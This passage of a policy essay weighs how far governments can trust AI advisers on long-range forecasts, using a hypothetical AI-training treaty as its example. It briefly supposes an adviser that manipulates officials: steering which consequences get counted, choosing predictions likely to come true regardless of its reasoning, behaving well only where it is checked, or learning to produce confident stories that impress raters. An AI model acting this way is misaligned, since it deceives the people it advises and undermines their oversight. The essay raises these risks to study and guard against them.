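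Officials could ask the AI for forecasts only and supply the values themselves. This makes the disagreement easier to see, but the AI can still influence which values count if officials let it choose which consequences to forecast. It might, for example, cover accidents and economic growth but leave out the effect on civil liberties.

An accurate AI adviser can still fail to improve the judgment of the people it advises. Finnveden distinguishes an AI that is right from one that leads people to the truth. Officials might ignore a correct warning because its explanation confused them, or take a 30% risk to mean that nothing will happen. The Brier score of the AI's own forecasts would not reflect either problem, but researchers could detect both by scoring officials' forecasts with and without the AI's help.

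### The debate over AI advice

The main argument for AI advice is that governments already make poor decisions without it. Finnveden thinks that most of the risk of AI takeover comes from mistakes by people who don't want it. He writes that his estimate of the risk would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) argues that even a system that was mediocre by superforecasters' standards could improve on intuition and punditry. The government's human advisers probably have no measured record on questions like the treaty either, so it would be unfair to ignore the AI for lacking one.

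Officials may trust the AI much further than its record justifies. Forethought acknowledges this danger, saying that current models often fail to detect when a question is unlike those they have learned from, and that base rates help least on some of the most important questions. A human expert on arms control might say that a treaty is unlike anything she has studied, while an AI that fails to detect this may give a percentage as precise as its forecast for next month's interest rates.

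Developers can't wait for the outcomes of long-range forecasts before training a model, which is an obstacle for both Finnveden and his critics. For forecasts more than a year ahead, Finnveden expects developers to rely on human feedback. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes why this could fail. The paper is about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and it warns about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If people who rate forecasts about 2046 are too impressed by confident stories, a model trained on their ratings will learn to produce them.

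Finnveden proposes that researchers use forecasts one to 12 months ahead to find out which kinds of argument lead people to accurate answers, then reward the same kinds of argument on long-range questions. He wants the lessons to be simple enough for people to understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. This seems better than rewarding whatever sounds convincing. It doesn't show that a kind of argument that works over six months will work over 20 years, but it lets people consider whether there is reason to expect that. For example, officials told to start from past cases can see that the treaty has no close precedent, but they can't learn much from a 100,000-word set of instructions that produces good scores for unclear reasons.

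Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging AI work where experiments or mathematics can expose mistakes. He is more worried about work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing, such as futurism and some political debates. He also considers forecasting easier to evaluate than the conceptual parts of alignment research. These views are compatible because a forecast about next month can soon be checked, unlike a forecast about the treaty's effects. He hopes people can test methods for judging AI work on questions with known answers, then use them on questions without. One such method is to have two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. But he accepts that nobody knows the limits of such methods, and he doubts that a large team of people without the relevant training could assess new research in string theory this way.

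Forethought also proposes tools that simulate a decision in words hundreds of times. AI systems would play the governments and companies affected by the treaty, and another AI, the "game master", would decide what their choices lead to. The simulations could help officials think of problems they had missed. Running 500 simulations instead of 50 would reduce the effect of chance but not of the game master's bias. If the game master overestimates what inspectors can find, the treaty will succeed in nearly every run, and the officials may mistake that for strong evidence.

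More money won't remove some of these limits. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that as AI takes over more research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to quickly build strong tools for finding out what is true. That could give the government better searches and far more practice questions, but it would still have to wait for the results of the next 20 years. Finnveden also suggests that groups with different political loyalties could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the systems converge. Agreement would reassure people who fear political bias, but the systems could still share a mistake.

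### Deciding how far to rely on the adviser

Testing the adviser over longer and longer horizons is the most direct way to find out how well its skill lasts. Carlsmith describes the same approach for problems of increasing difficulty. If people can check answers at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. Good results are evidence that it would also do well on level 3, provided it isn't deliberately behaving well only on the levels people can check.

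The jump from the longest test to 20 years would still be very large. Suppose that, after correction for luck, systems' skill at 90 days correlates at 0.81 with their skill at one year. If the correlation falls by a tenth each time the horizon doubles, it will still be 0.51 at 20 years, which would give the adviser an edge of about 1.2 standard deviations. If it instead falls by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time, it will be practically zero at 20 years. The one-year result fits both patterns equally well. Three-year results would help distinguish them, since the correlation would be 0.68 under the first pattern and 0.46 under the second. ForecastBench will have its first three-year results in 2027, though only for old models.

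Officials can learn something sooner by asking what the adviser's reasoning implies for the next few months. Suppose it recommends signing on the grounds that inspectors can find hidden data centres by their electricity use. It should then be willing to predict the results of trial inspections. If it gives each independent trial a 70% chance of success and a sceptic gives each a 40% chance, it would take about 16 trials on average for the results to favour whichever of them is right by 20 to 1. Sceptics should help choose the tests, because an AI trying to get the government to sign could pick predictions that are likely to come true whether or not its reasoning is sound.

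Forethought similarly suggests that the parts of a simulated scenario that resolve could inform trust in the parts that don't. How much trust should carry over depends on how closely the parts are connected. Successful trials would support the claim that inspectors can find data centres. They would provide much less evidence about whether governments will punish a cheat in 2040, and none about whether the adviser is honest.

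The third proposal is to rely on the adviser only for the kinds of questions people have tested it on. Forethought suggests that forecasting tools warn users where their record is weak, and that developers publish where their systems do well and badly. To apply the proposal to the treaty, the officials would have to divide the decision into smaller questions.

| Question | When officials can check the answer | What the 90-day record adds |
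|---|---|---|
| Does the draft let companies avoid the cap by training abroad? | At once, by reading it | Little, because lawyers can check the answer themselves |
| Will the other main signatory ratify within 90 days? | In 90 days | A lot, if the adviser is honest |
| Will inspectors report a serious violation within two years? | In two years, if the treaty takes effect | Some, depending on how well skill lasts |
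| Would the treaty reduce the risk of catastrophe over 20 years? | Never, because only one option happens | Very little |
| Is the reduction in risk worth the cost? | Never | Nothing |

The adviser may be very useful on the first question even if it has no forecasting record. If it finds a loophole in the draft, lawyers can confirm it within hours. Using AI for suggestions that people can verify requires much less trust than accepting its overall recommendation.

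Because models often fail to recognise unfamiliar questions, people other than the adviser should decide which type each question belongs to, and they should do so before hearing the advice. Otherwise officials who like the answer will be tempted to say that a 20-year question is much the same as the 90-day ones. However, strict limits could make a government ignore a correct warning about something it has never tested, so it makes sense to investigate such a warning even if the record gives no reason to believe it.

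Governments can also change the decision to depend less on untested forecasts. If the treaty let countries leave after two years without penalty, the officials would mainly need to forecast those two years. They would still have to judge whether the government could really leave by then, since foreign inspectors might already have learned secrets and companies might have cancelled data centres that take years to build.
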